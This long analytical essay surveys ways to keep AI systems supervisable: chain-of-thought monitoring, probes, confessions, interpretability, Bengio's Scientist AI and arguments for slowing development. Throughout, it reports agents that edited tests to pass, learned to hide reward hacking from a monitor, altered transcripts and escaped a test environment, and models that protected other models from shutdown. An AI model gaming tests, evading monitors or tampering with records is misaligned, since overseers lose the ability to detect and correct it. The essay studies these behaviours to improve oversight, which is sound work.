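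An agent rewarded only for passing the tests cheated more and more as training went on. But it wrote openly about cheating in its reasoning, and by the middle of training, a monitor that read only that reasoning caught almost every case. A second agent was rewarded only if it passed the tests without setting off the monitor. It cheated less often than the first and wrote more honest solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one example, this agent discussed several sensible ways to fix the code and then changed a test to make it pass.

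A hypothetical example shows why this can be a bad trade. Suppose the first agent cheats on 50 of 100 tasks and the monitor catches 49, while the second cheats on 30 and the monitor catches one. The second agent cheats less, but it leaves the developer with 29 undetected cheats instead of one and much less reason to suspect a problem.

The agent could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning that it was cheating. For a while, the penalty did more good than harm. Baker and colleagues could see when that changed because they had another way to detect cheating. On most real tasks, a developer would have only the monitor, and its results would look excellent even if the agent were still cheating.

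The researchers also used the monitor as a filter after training, letting an agent try up to 32 times to produce a solution that the monitor accepted. Midway through training, the unpenalised agent often failed all 32 times, so the researchers at least knew that something was wrong. The penalised agent always got a solution accepted, but from about a quarter of the way into training, its accepted solutions were increasingly likely to be cheats.

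The experiment has limits. Its monitor couldn't see the agent's actions, and a monitor that could would probably have noticed the edited tests. The cheats were also simple enough to carry out without much written planning, and more complicated ones may be harder to hide.

Something similar happened by accident at Google in 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the company's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, and the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

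The first figure measures only how often the model talked about hacking, so a developer who relied on it alone might wrongly conclude that the model had mostly stopped cheating. Google also looked at the solutions and found that features associated with reward hacking had become 26% more common. If the number of hacks grew by the same proportion, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46. This estimate is rough because the features are signs of hacking rather than a count of hacks, but nothing in these figures suggests that the model's behaviour improved.

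The penalty is the most likely reason the model stopped discussing its hacks, though it might have stopped for another reason, such as the hacks becoming routine. Google compared the run with a similar one in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, and in that run the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate throughout. Google's case is smaller than OpenAI's and less carefully controlled, but it shows that a developer can damage its own monitoring without deciding to take that risk.

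### Leaving the reasoning alone

The simplest safeguard is to hide the chain of thought from anything that scores the model. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers, all else equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice", and to avoid training it for any purpose except better outputs and actions. After the Google incident, a sensible precaution would be an automatic check that scorers have no access to the reasoning.

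Less direct pressures on a model's reasoning are harder to remove. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give polite answers may also make its reasoning more guarded. A penalty for long reasoning, meant to save money, may lead the model to do more of the work internally without writing it out. If raters see the reasoning, it can influence which answers they prefer.

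Even repairing flawed training tasks, the compromise some people propose for oversight assistants, creates a little pressure. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used their monitor to find exploitable tasks and then fixed them. If developers fix only the loopholes a monitor can find, training may gradually favour cheats the monitor misses. The researchers had seen no evidence of this effect, and the alternative was to leave known loopholes open.

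Leaving a model's reasoning unaltered can conflict with openness to the public. The Frontier Model Forum shares the worry that led OpenAI to hide o1-preview's reasoning from users, and doesn't recommend publishing internal chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* doesn't take a position, because users who could see the reasoning might also report problems. Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary of the reasoning from a separate model, which would remove some of the pressure to alter it, but outsiders would then have to trust the summary.

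Nor does everyone accept that reasoning should go completely untrained. Step-level reward might make models reason more safely, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* would accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose extra training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which measures how much easier the output is to predict for someone who has read the reasoning. In general form:

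information = average of [log₂ p(output | task, reasoning) − log₂ p(output | task)]

Suppose someone who knows only the refund task estimates a 10% chance that the agent will edit a test. If reading the agent's reasoning raises that estimate to 80%, and the agent does edit the test, the reasoning supplied three bits of information. If the reasoning contained only harmless remarks and left the estimate at 10%, it supplied none.

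No monitor takes part in this training, so the model can't learn to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models whose reasoning hadn't degraded in this way. These results are encouraging, but reasoning that predicts what a model will do may still leave out why. It is also unclear whether the improvement survives large-scale reinforcement learning.

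### Measuring what could be lost

Developers can't protect monitorability if they don't know when it is falling. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* suggests several tests. One model can rate how clear another's reasoning is. Researchers can alter part of a chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They can also measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, or run a monitor on agents in situations where some will misbehave and count how much of the misbehavior it catches.

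In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers present a broad set of monitorability tests. Some change a model's situation and check whether its reasoning reveals the effect, while others ask a monitor to determine how the model reached its answer or whether the output has some property of concern. Monitors that read the model's reasoning generally did better than those that saw only its actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Frontier models were mostly, though not perfectly, monitorable.

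The same researchers improved the results by asking models follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind their replies. For instance, after the refund agent finishes, its supervisor could ask whether it changed any tests. The agent might deny it, but its reasoning about how to answer could still reveal that it had.

These tests are most useful during training, when developers can still return to an earlier version of the model. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its reasoning shows, but nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. By late 2025, Korbak was pleased to see OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussing monitorability in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

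Both *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and the Frontier Model Forum say the results should affect what developers build. The Forum would count a loss of monitorability as a significant drawback of any architecture that lets a model reason at length without writing its reasoning down. For example, it says a developer might reject a change that slightly increases capability but makes the reasoning much less legible. That case is easy, but the Forum gives no rule for a change that makes a model much more capable and somewhat harder to read, which is the choice a company is more likely to find difficult.

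Developers may already be making that choice. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) points out that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a design that reuses layers and so allows more unwritten reasoning. The Forum's norms are voluntary, and its preference for architectures that need written reasoning applies only "all else equal", so a company could adopt a looped design without clearly violating them.

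### Reading activations

If written reasoning becomes less informative, supervisors could look at the numbers the network computes as it works, which researchers call activations. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them. To build one, researchers collect activations from examples with and without some behaviour, such as deception, and fit a weight to each number. For a set of activations a, the probe's estimate is:

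P(behaviour) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here w·a means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and b is a constant. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 1, 0.5 and 2, and b = −1, w·a + b is 1.5 and the estimate is about 82%. A real probe uses thousands of numbers but takes very little extra computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

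Probes have moved from research into regular use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes them as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. A model-based reviewer comes next, followed by an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, with people responding at the end. Probes suit the first layer because they take little compute and can run on everything, while carefully investigating every action would take far too much.

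A probe can be wrong when a model's work differs from the examples used to train the probe. János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes trained on short texts worked poorly on long ones, and they had to design new kinds before using probes to detect misuse of Gemini. A probe also gives only a likelihood. It might alert a supervisor that the refund agent is being deceptive without indicating which function to check. And if developers penalised a model whenever a probe fired, they could teach the model to evade the probe, much as OpenAI's agent learned to evade the chain-of-thought monitor.

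### Training models to confess

Another method is to ask the model for a separate report after it has answered. OpenAI researchers tested these reports, called confessions, with GPT-5 Thinking in late 2025. In each one, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and says whether it followed them. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the original answer. An agent that cheated on the refund tests would therefore lose no reward by admitting it.

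In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in only 4.4% of cases on average. This is a good result, and the method puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought. But a model can't confess to a bug it hasn't noticed, and a model that is deliberately deceiving its developer might also lie in its confession if it expected the judge not to notice. Confessions are best treated as another kind of testimony, since they don't give the supervisor direct access to the network.

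### Interpretability as a replacement

Interpretability research could do better than any of these methods by showing what a model computed even when the model didn't write it down. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. Interpretability and searching the training data both helped, so the result doesn't show that interpretability alone would have been enough.

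Anthropic also used interpretability to study Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it that year. Its researchers found internal patterns linked to recognising that a situation was an artificial test. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more. A supervisor reading only the model's output could have missed how much its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test.

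In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum held that interpretability did "not yet meet this bar", meaning that it did not yet provide a similar level of insight to the chain of thought, particularly into long and complex reasoning. A probe can detect a pattern associated with cheating, and an interpretability researcher may find which parts of a network recognise a test. Neither shows a supervisor, as several pages of reasoning can, how an agent considered a plan, ran into trouble and chose another. A month earlier, in a passage Henry quotes, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had written that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning the behaviours of large models acting as agents in complex environments, with long chains of thought.

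By December 2026, the tools had improved, but the Forum's judgement still seemed correct. OpenAI was using probes routinely, but it relied on more thorough reviewers to back them up. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute concluded that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning. It also found that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening.

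The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the gap. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. The investigators relied mainly on transcripts, some of which the agents had altered. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Better interpretability tools would not have helped much, because nobody could run the model.

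## The case for building AI that is transparent by design

Training can easily make a model's reasoning less readable. Some researchers therefore conclude that transparency added to today's models will always be fragile, and that developers should build a different kind of system. Yoshua Bengio, the best known of these researchers, described the companies' approach in the April 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours as a game of cat and mouse, in which developers patch one bad behaviour after another. Bengio's alternative is Scientist AI, and LawZero, launched in Montreal in June 2025, exists largely to develop it.

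Bengio argues that both main stages of training give models goals that nobody chose. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, possibly including their wish to survive. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever pleases people or gets a result. As evidence that pretraining matters, Bengio cites experiments in which models disobeyed instructions to protect other models from being shut down. That behaviour earns no obvious reward, but models may have learned it by imitating people, who protect others like themselves.

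In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a mixture of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world). They want to increase intelligence and limit the other two.

### Separating claims from facts

Scientist AI would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, whereas an ordinary language model learns what people are likely to write. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that this starts with sorting the training data. Measurements, program outputs and proved results (including machine-checked proofs) are recorded as facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act", a record of who said what, where and when.

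For the refund agent, the records might look like this:

| Source | Training record | What the record treats as true |
|---|---|---|
| Payment log | Order 1,042 received two payments of £35 | The two payments |
| Agent's summary | The agent wrote on 3 March: "Every customer is paid once" | Only that the agent wrote this |
| Customer's email | A customer wrote on 5 March: "Your refunds are a disgrace" | Only that the customer wrote this |

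Engineers would choose one category for each data source, so nobody would have to verify individual statements. The data on most subjects people care about, such as politics and psychology, would consist almost entirely of communication acts. The facts from mathematics and programming are included mainly to teach the network what a factual statement looks like, so that people can later ask about other subjects in the same form.

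Training would then work roughly as follows:

1. A network called the predictor reads a statement and its context, and estimates the probability that the statement is true.
2. When the data contain a claim, a second component, the explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for it. These must include whether the claim is true, and could also include the speaker's motives.
3. The predictor assigns probabilities to the proposed facts. Training favours probabilities that help explain the records and are consistent with one another.
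4. For a difficult question, the explainer can propose several sets of facts, and the system averages the answers they lead to.

The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that someone would reach by starting from a broad set of theories and updating them correctly on all the records:

P(y | x, D)

Here y is the statement, x is the context of the question and D is the fixed set of training records. The starting weights favour simpler theories. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its weight, a theory ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. To end up with equal weight, it has to make the records 1,024 times more probable than the shorter theory does.

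Suppose 70% of an agent's refund programs are correct. The agent writes "every customer is paid once" after 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the faulty ones. A model trained to imitate the agent should expect that sentence about 85% of the time. But once the agent has written it, the chance that it is true is:

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) ≈ 79%

If the payment log then shows a double payment, the second probability should drop to almost zero, however often the agent repeats its claim. In practice, nobody would supply the 70%, 95% and 60%, so the predictor would have to infer how reliable the agent is from everything else in the data.

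A supervisor could read the explainer's proposed facts and their probabilities, and see which ones the answer relied on. The steps in a chain of thought, by comparison, are not required to support its conclusion. The form of the answer and explanation would make them transparent, but the network that produces each probability would be as opaque as any other large model.

### Predicting without a stake in the outcome

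A footballer playing for Brazil can predict that Brazil will lose and then make the prediction come true by playing badly. LawZero uses this example to show why an accurate predictor isn't necessarily safe. An AI system rewarded for accurate predictions might learn to make the world easier to predict, or to obtain more computing power for its successors.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires training to ignore the consequences of the predictor's answers. Developers score the predictor only against a fixed set of records. They can't reward it for what happens after it gives an answer, or choose between saved versions by how well their forecasts turned out. They can, however, add later outcomes to the data for a new training run.

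The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, because a question about those effects is just another question about the world. Bengio compares it to a climate model, which calculates what will happen but has no goal for how people use the result.

The paper also gives a mathematical version of this requirement. If two futures are equally likely given the past, swapping them should not change how training treats the predictor. In one toy example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer equally hard towards −5 from the mirrored points. But it could steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries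 apply, and the authors acknowledge that outsiders would find the requirement hard to verify by testing a finished model.

### The predictor as a guardrail

LawZero's nearest practical goal is to put the predictor between an existing agent and the world. Before the agent acts, a program asks the predictor how likely a specified harm would be with and without the action. In the paper, which applies the same check to releasing an answer, the added risk is:

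added risk = ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the chance of harm if the system releases the answer and p₀ is the chance if it withholds it. Negative results count as zero. If the added risk reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer.

Suppose merging the refund code would raise the chance of serious overpayments from 1% to 20%. Measured in log-odds, the added risk is 3.2, so a threshold of 1 would block the merge. But the same threshold would allow an action that raised a risk from 50% to 70%, which adds only 0.85, and block one that raised a risk from one in a billion to one in 100 million, which adds 2.3. A practical guardrail would probably also need a limit on absolute risk.

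Bengio thinks this would improve on the monitors companies use now. A more capable agent may easily outwit a small classifier, and a full-sized language model may have hidden goals of its own. A predictor built in a different way would be less likely to share the agent's faults. LawZero also expects the predictor to be less vulnerable to common tricks for manipulating chatbots. It would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as something somebody wrote, because it has never learned to follow instructions. That is plausible, though an attacker could still try to mislead the predictor with false evidence.

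### From predictor to agent

People mostly want agents, and a predictor doesn't act by itself. Bengio proposes using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal, then choosing an action based on those estimates. The predictor could learn which actions work from records of any agent's behaviour, instead of through trial and error with rewards.

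But searching for the best action can also find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 dangerous actions, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio would use the same network to choose actions and to estimate harm, and would train both together. The network would also estimate its uncertainty about each answer, so that training didn't push the agent towards actions the guardrail couldn't judge reliably.

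This should reduce the problem, but it won't catch mistakes that the network makes with great confidence. Bengio says the mathematics behind the predictor can extend to such an agent. The 2026 paper doesn't cover agents, and in April Bengio expected the agent to take "more years than months".

### What the 2026 paper proves

Training never produces a perfect predictor, so the paper's main theorem concerns imperfect ones. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than the designers allow. They group possible predictors by loss, which measures how far their answers are from the target, and prove that at every step of training:

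P(predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, when the network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share at any level. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines of algebra. The difficult part is showing that R and C are small, which the paper supports with arguments but no measurements. It argues that R should be small because the harms in question require many coordinated errors. In its example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The paper also argues that C should be small because nothing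 in training rewards harm.

They also give a simpler result for readers who doubt this argument. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, and if the posterior is safe behind its guardrail, the predictor will become safe too. The result requires no assumption about C, but it doesn't cover the imperfect predictors produced during training. It also assumes that answers that pass the guardrail individually are safe together. If each answer raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the increases added up, 1,000 answers could turn a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%.

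The case for accuracy assumes that at least one correct theory of the world is among those the system can consider, that the data contain enough information to find it, and that the causes at work in the past will still operate in the future. It also assumes that the predictor will learn what factual statements mean in fields where it has seen hardly any verified facts.

The guarantee doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation. It also measures danger as expected under the posterior, so it could miss a hazard that the records don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues leave out rigged training data, attacks through the prompt, agents built on the predictor and interactions between several predictors. They specify what sorting the training text must achieve but provide no finished method for doing it, and the paper contains no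 experiments.

### How good are the replies to objections?

One objection that Bengio and colleagues answer is that any sufficiently capable system with a lasting aim, even the aim of predicting well, may start to seek resources or protect itself. They reply that training never rewards the predictor for changing the world, so it would not teach the predictor to do so. This is a good answer to the worry about reinforcement learning, but it is less complete for a product that goes through many versions. If a company keeps only the versions whose answers bring in customers, it selects predictors for the effects of their answers, even though no single training run does. LawZero's rules would therefore have to cover the company's choices as well as the training program.

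A network might also acquire a hidden goal by accident and give deceptive answers to pursue it. The reply, the weakest of the replies, is that such networks are extremely rare and that there is no particular reason for training to find them. But the 10,000 errors in the chatbot example could all have one cause, such as a tendency to underestimate harm that builds up slowly. If one network in a million had that tendency, R would be about 10^−6, far more than 10^−20,000. If training then made the tendency 10,000 times more common, the bound on the risk would be 1%.

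The theorem doesn't assume independent errors, and the paper acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be more common if the training objective barely penalises the relevant mistakes. It suggests searching for them at particular levels of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The guardrail offers limited protection here because it relies on harm estimates from the same network.

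Bengio and colleagues offer a better answer to the problem of predictions that influence events. The predictor would estimate the effect of publishing each possible forecast, and a separate program would choose one by a rule that people can inspect. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 95% chance if the forecast is higher, because customers panic. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate once published, and the program could choose 5% because it leads to less harm. Sometimes no forecast would stay accurate once published, as when a warning of a traffic jam keeps drivers away, and the program would then look for the closest match. This solves most of the technical problem, but somebody still has to write the rule. For a question such as who will win an election, that person could have a great deal of power.

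The last of these objections concerns latent knowledge, which is what a network has worked out but may not report. A model trained on human text might know that the refund code is faulty and still answer as a typical reviewer would. Because the predictor uses the same language for observed and hidden facts, Bengio hopes people can ask it directly whether the code is faulty. Bengio argues in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

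That depends on whether the factual form of a question keeps its meaning outside mathematics and programming. The predictor might instead learn to answer as a careful expert would, and the difference would show only where the experts were wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect training to penalise this, since the truth should explain more of the data than expert opinion does. They also propose tests, such as checking whether answers stay consistent across translations, paraphrases and contradictions. These tests would catch inconsistent answers, but a predictor that imitated an expert consistently could pass them. Bengio and colleagues concede that they have only partly solved the problem and that some of the network's beliefs may never be expressed in words.

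### Readable agents made from opaque parts

Scientist AI puts decisions in ordinary code that people can inspect and leaves prediction to a neural network. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) applies a similar division to work done by many AI models. One group of models proposes plans, others criticise them and predict their effects, and people choose a plan. Agents then carry it out in limited steps, while further models compare the results with the plan's expected results.

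For the refund system, a manager might receive three plans with their expected costs and risks, choose one, and give an agent permission to change only the payment code. If a customer received two payments, investigators could see whether the plan was bad, a critic missed the fault, or the agent didn't follow its instructions. Nobody would need to understand how the models work internally. Developers could build much of this with existing models, and some agent products already separate planning from review.

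The main danger is that the parts may fail together or cooperate against their supervisors. Drexler proposes varying the models, their training and the information they receive, and giving them narrow tasks without a shared memory. This would make coordination harder, but copies of one frontier model in different roles would provide little of that variety. Developers could also undo the separation by training the whole group on its final results, because the parts might then develop a shorthand that works well but that people can't understand. Open agency makes the organisation of the work transparent, but supervisors would still need other methods to examine the models themselves.

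### Networks with simpler wiring

Other researchers want to change the network itself. In an ordinary network, each unit connects to many others, and a single calculation can be spread across thousands of connections. A sparse network keeps most of its connections at zero throughout training, so each unit can influence only a few others.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small models trained on Python code. They gave the models simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without ruining its performance. The parts that remained were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted about as well overall.

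In the quotation-mark task, the researchers could follow the whole calculation. One unit detected that a quotation mark had opened, and another recorded whether it was single or double. A later step copied the opening mark's type to the end. This is a much more complete explanation than a probe provides.

At a given size, the sparser networks were less capable, and matching the capability of an ordinary network took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Larger networks improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of active connections. If those ratios held for a frontier model, a training run that now costs $1 billion would cost at least $100 billion. Sparse networks therefore look more useful for studying how models perform particular tasks than for replacing frontier models.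 The researchers also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, which might make some of the ordinary model's calculations easier to understand without rebuilding it.

### Too late and too expensive?

Critics of Scientist AI, as Wiblin summarises them, say it may arrive too late to matter because frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. A transparent system that is years behind won't replace the models companies sell, and it may not be able to supervise them.

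This charge is worth taking seriously because LawZero's funding, though large for a nonprofit, is still far from enough. In April 2026, Bengio put its philanthropic funding at about $35 million and said that a full-scale model would need billions. Canada and Germany have since promised up to 300 million dollars, according to a Chinese-language release on PR Newswire. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that a solution was possible "in a reasonable number of years", but acknowledged that few researchers who worry about catastrophic risks shared his optimism.

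Bengio answers that Scientist AI can reuse nearly everything the companies already have, including their network designs, raw data and training techniques. Only the form of the data and the training objective would change, so a model should cost about as much to train as an ordinary one of the same size. He even expects it to be more capable, because a system that learns causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin objects that companies would presumably be investing heavily if that were likely. Bengio replies that they are too absorbed in competing with each other to consider a different approach.

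The plan could also produce useful models before the full system is finished. LawZero wants to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also wants to retrain larger existing models with the new objective and test whether this reduces deception without reducing capability. Either the new or the retrained models could serve as early guardrails while work on the agent continues. If the results are good, Bengio hopes that companies or a coalition of countries will pay for a larger version.

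This is a reasonable answer for the guardrail, which companies could add to their existing systems. It is much less convincing for the guarantee, because the mathematics requires training from scratch. The version that could arrive soonest would start from a model that has already learned to imitate people, which Bengio considers dangerous. A guardrail also has to understand the actions it judges. Bengio thinks it may need less computation than the agent because it specialises in assessing harm, but he warns that a clever agent may find loopholes in a weaker guardrail.

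Wiblin gave a hypothetical example in which patching today's models cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, and a better method removes the remaining 10%. Patching would then have four times the expected benefit, so most of the effort should go into it. But it would still leave a 10% chance of disaster, and Bengio would not accept even 1%. In October 2026 he urged employees who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He wants both kinds of work to go ahead, and argues that developing an alternative would cost a fraction of what the companies already spend.

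Even the small comparisons may be hard to interpret. LawZero found that most open models it tried scored lower on standard benchmarks after a little extra training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. So if a model scores lower after it is retrained to be honest, the cause could as easily be its inflated original score as a real loss of ability.

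## The case for holding capability back until supervision catches up

Scientist AI, like almost every other method of supervision, needs time that its developers may not get. Some people therefore want AI developers to train or use a stronger model only once they can supervise it well enough.

Capability can be held back in several ways. In a voluntary slowdown, a developer chooses to wait. Under a binding safety bar, every developer must satisfy an outside body before taking the next step. A general halt stops frontier development everywhere, usually with no date for resuming.

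Pachocki wants voluntary slowdowns now and binding bars as soon as governments or auditors can enforce them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also prefers bars, which would apply again at each new level of capability and which developers could realistically pass. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, longtime advocates of a halt, would use it to make people more intelligent so that smarter researchers could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, probably longer than a halt would last.

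### Waiting for confidence in monitoring

Pachocki argues that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned to unfamiliar situations, so a developer can't infer from its training methods that a new model will behave well. It has to train the model and then check how it behaves. That makes the ability to check a model arguably even more important than the techniques for aligning it. Because OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, its main way of checking, Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

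As a forecast, this is doubtful, because a company can train a model that it can't monitor, and customers may well buy it. Monitoring will limit progress only if companies choose to wait or someone forces them to.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own when it needs to. But Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday on the day Pachocki's essay appeared. The company was asking the industry to slow down while rapidly automating its own work. These positions are compatible if OpenAI would stop once others did, but outsiders have only the company's word that it would.

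Carlsmith describes two ways a developer can slow down alone. It can use the months it is ahead to work on safety or, if it has no lead, drop out of the race and perhaps publish safety research for everyone else. Neither needs anyone else's agreement. But a four-month lead allows a delay of at most four months, and a company that drops out leaves the remaining companies as dangerous as before.

Relying on a company's judgement also bothers some people who agree with its decisions. When OpenAI scrapped its Astra 6.1 model in September 2026, Jasper Jackson of the news site Transformer thought the decision looked right but that OpenAI shouldn't be the one making it.

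Pachocki would turn companies' own safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, into widely mandated standards that developers must meet to continue development. Carlsmith compares this with nuclear power and commercial flight, where operators cannot legally proceed until a neutral body has certified that they meet clear standards. AI companies could go on competing and keep their secrets from one another. Before a dangerous step, each would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, to a regulator that builds no AI itself.

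### Accountability for what agents do

Lawyers have a different reason to insist on AI that people can scrutinize. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable by making it harder to scrutinize. They begin with the summer's incidents. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

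The refund agent shows why readable reasoning matters after such an event. Suppose customers receive £200,000 too much and the company sues the developer. If the agent's reasoning shows that it noticed the double payments and went ahead because the tests passed, the parties can argue about whether the developer should have trained the agent not to do this, or whether the company should have read the record. Without a readable record, they know little more than that the code was wrong, and the court has almost no evidence for deciding who was at fault.

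Existing law would be hard to apply even with good records. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds essential gaps in liability for agents' actions, especially the liability of the developers of the underlying models. LaRoche (2026) writes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. In the Hugging Face case, the relevant evidence included transcripts that agents had altered and a model that METR could not query.

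*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposed designing agents to obey human laws, since agents can increasingly do things that would be illegal if a person did them. This might prevent some harms that would otherwise end up in court, but someone would still have to check that the agents obeyed.

The accountability argument is a strong reason to avoid architectures that hide more of a model's reasoning, but it gives little reason to hold back a larger model whose work stays just as readable. A developer could address the concern by keeping logs and giving up certain designs, without slowing development overall.

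### Why competition works against waiting

Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty with the example of two countries deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. The same reasoning applies to two companies, A and B. A thinks the chance of human extinction is 10% if neither company races, 50% if only A races, and 60% if only B races. The last figure is higher because A trusts its own safety work more than B's.

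To turn these risks into scores, suppose A rates extinction 0, a future led by A 100, a future led by B 40, and a shared future 70. If A alone races, its expected score is 0.5 × 100 = 50. If B alone races, A expects 0.4 × 40 = 16. If neither races, A expects 0.9 × 70 = 63. If both race and each is equally likely to finish first, A expects the average of 50 and 16, or 33. B reasons the same way about itself. In the table, A's score comes first.

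| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 63, 63 | 16, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 16 | 33, 33 |

If B races, A does better by racing too. But if B holds back, A does better by holding back, because the lead isn't worth an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. The situation is stable if both race or if both hold back, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

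With q as the chance that B holds back, A should hold back if:

63q + 16(1 − q) > 50q + 33(1 − q)

This gives q > 17/30, or about 57%. A promise from B might not raise A's confidence that far, but a reliable inspection of B's data centres could. That level of confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. If each of five rivals is 85% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 44%.

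The result also depends on how dangerous the developers think racing is. Suppose A puts the extinction risk at 10% if only A races, 20% if only B races and 5% if neither does. If B waits, A scores 90 by racing and 66.5 by waiting. If B races, A scores 61 by racing too and 32 by waiting. Racing is now A's better choice whatever B does, even though both developers would prefer both waiting to both racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust isn't enough and the developers would need an enforced agreement.

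Carlsmith adds that a developer who sees no danger may not want an agreement. Better evidence about how models behave could therefore do as much as diplomacy to encourage restraint.

People often assume that AI companies are already in a prisoner's dilemma, and believing this can make it true. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026, described "this atmosphere of almost resignation" among staff who had accepted that the race was happening and just tried to make their own part of it safe. Bengio quotes him in the October letter urging such people to leave. The letter also mentions the 1946 American offer to put the atomic bomb under international control, which collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

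### Rivals who don't stop

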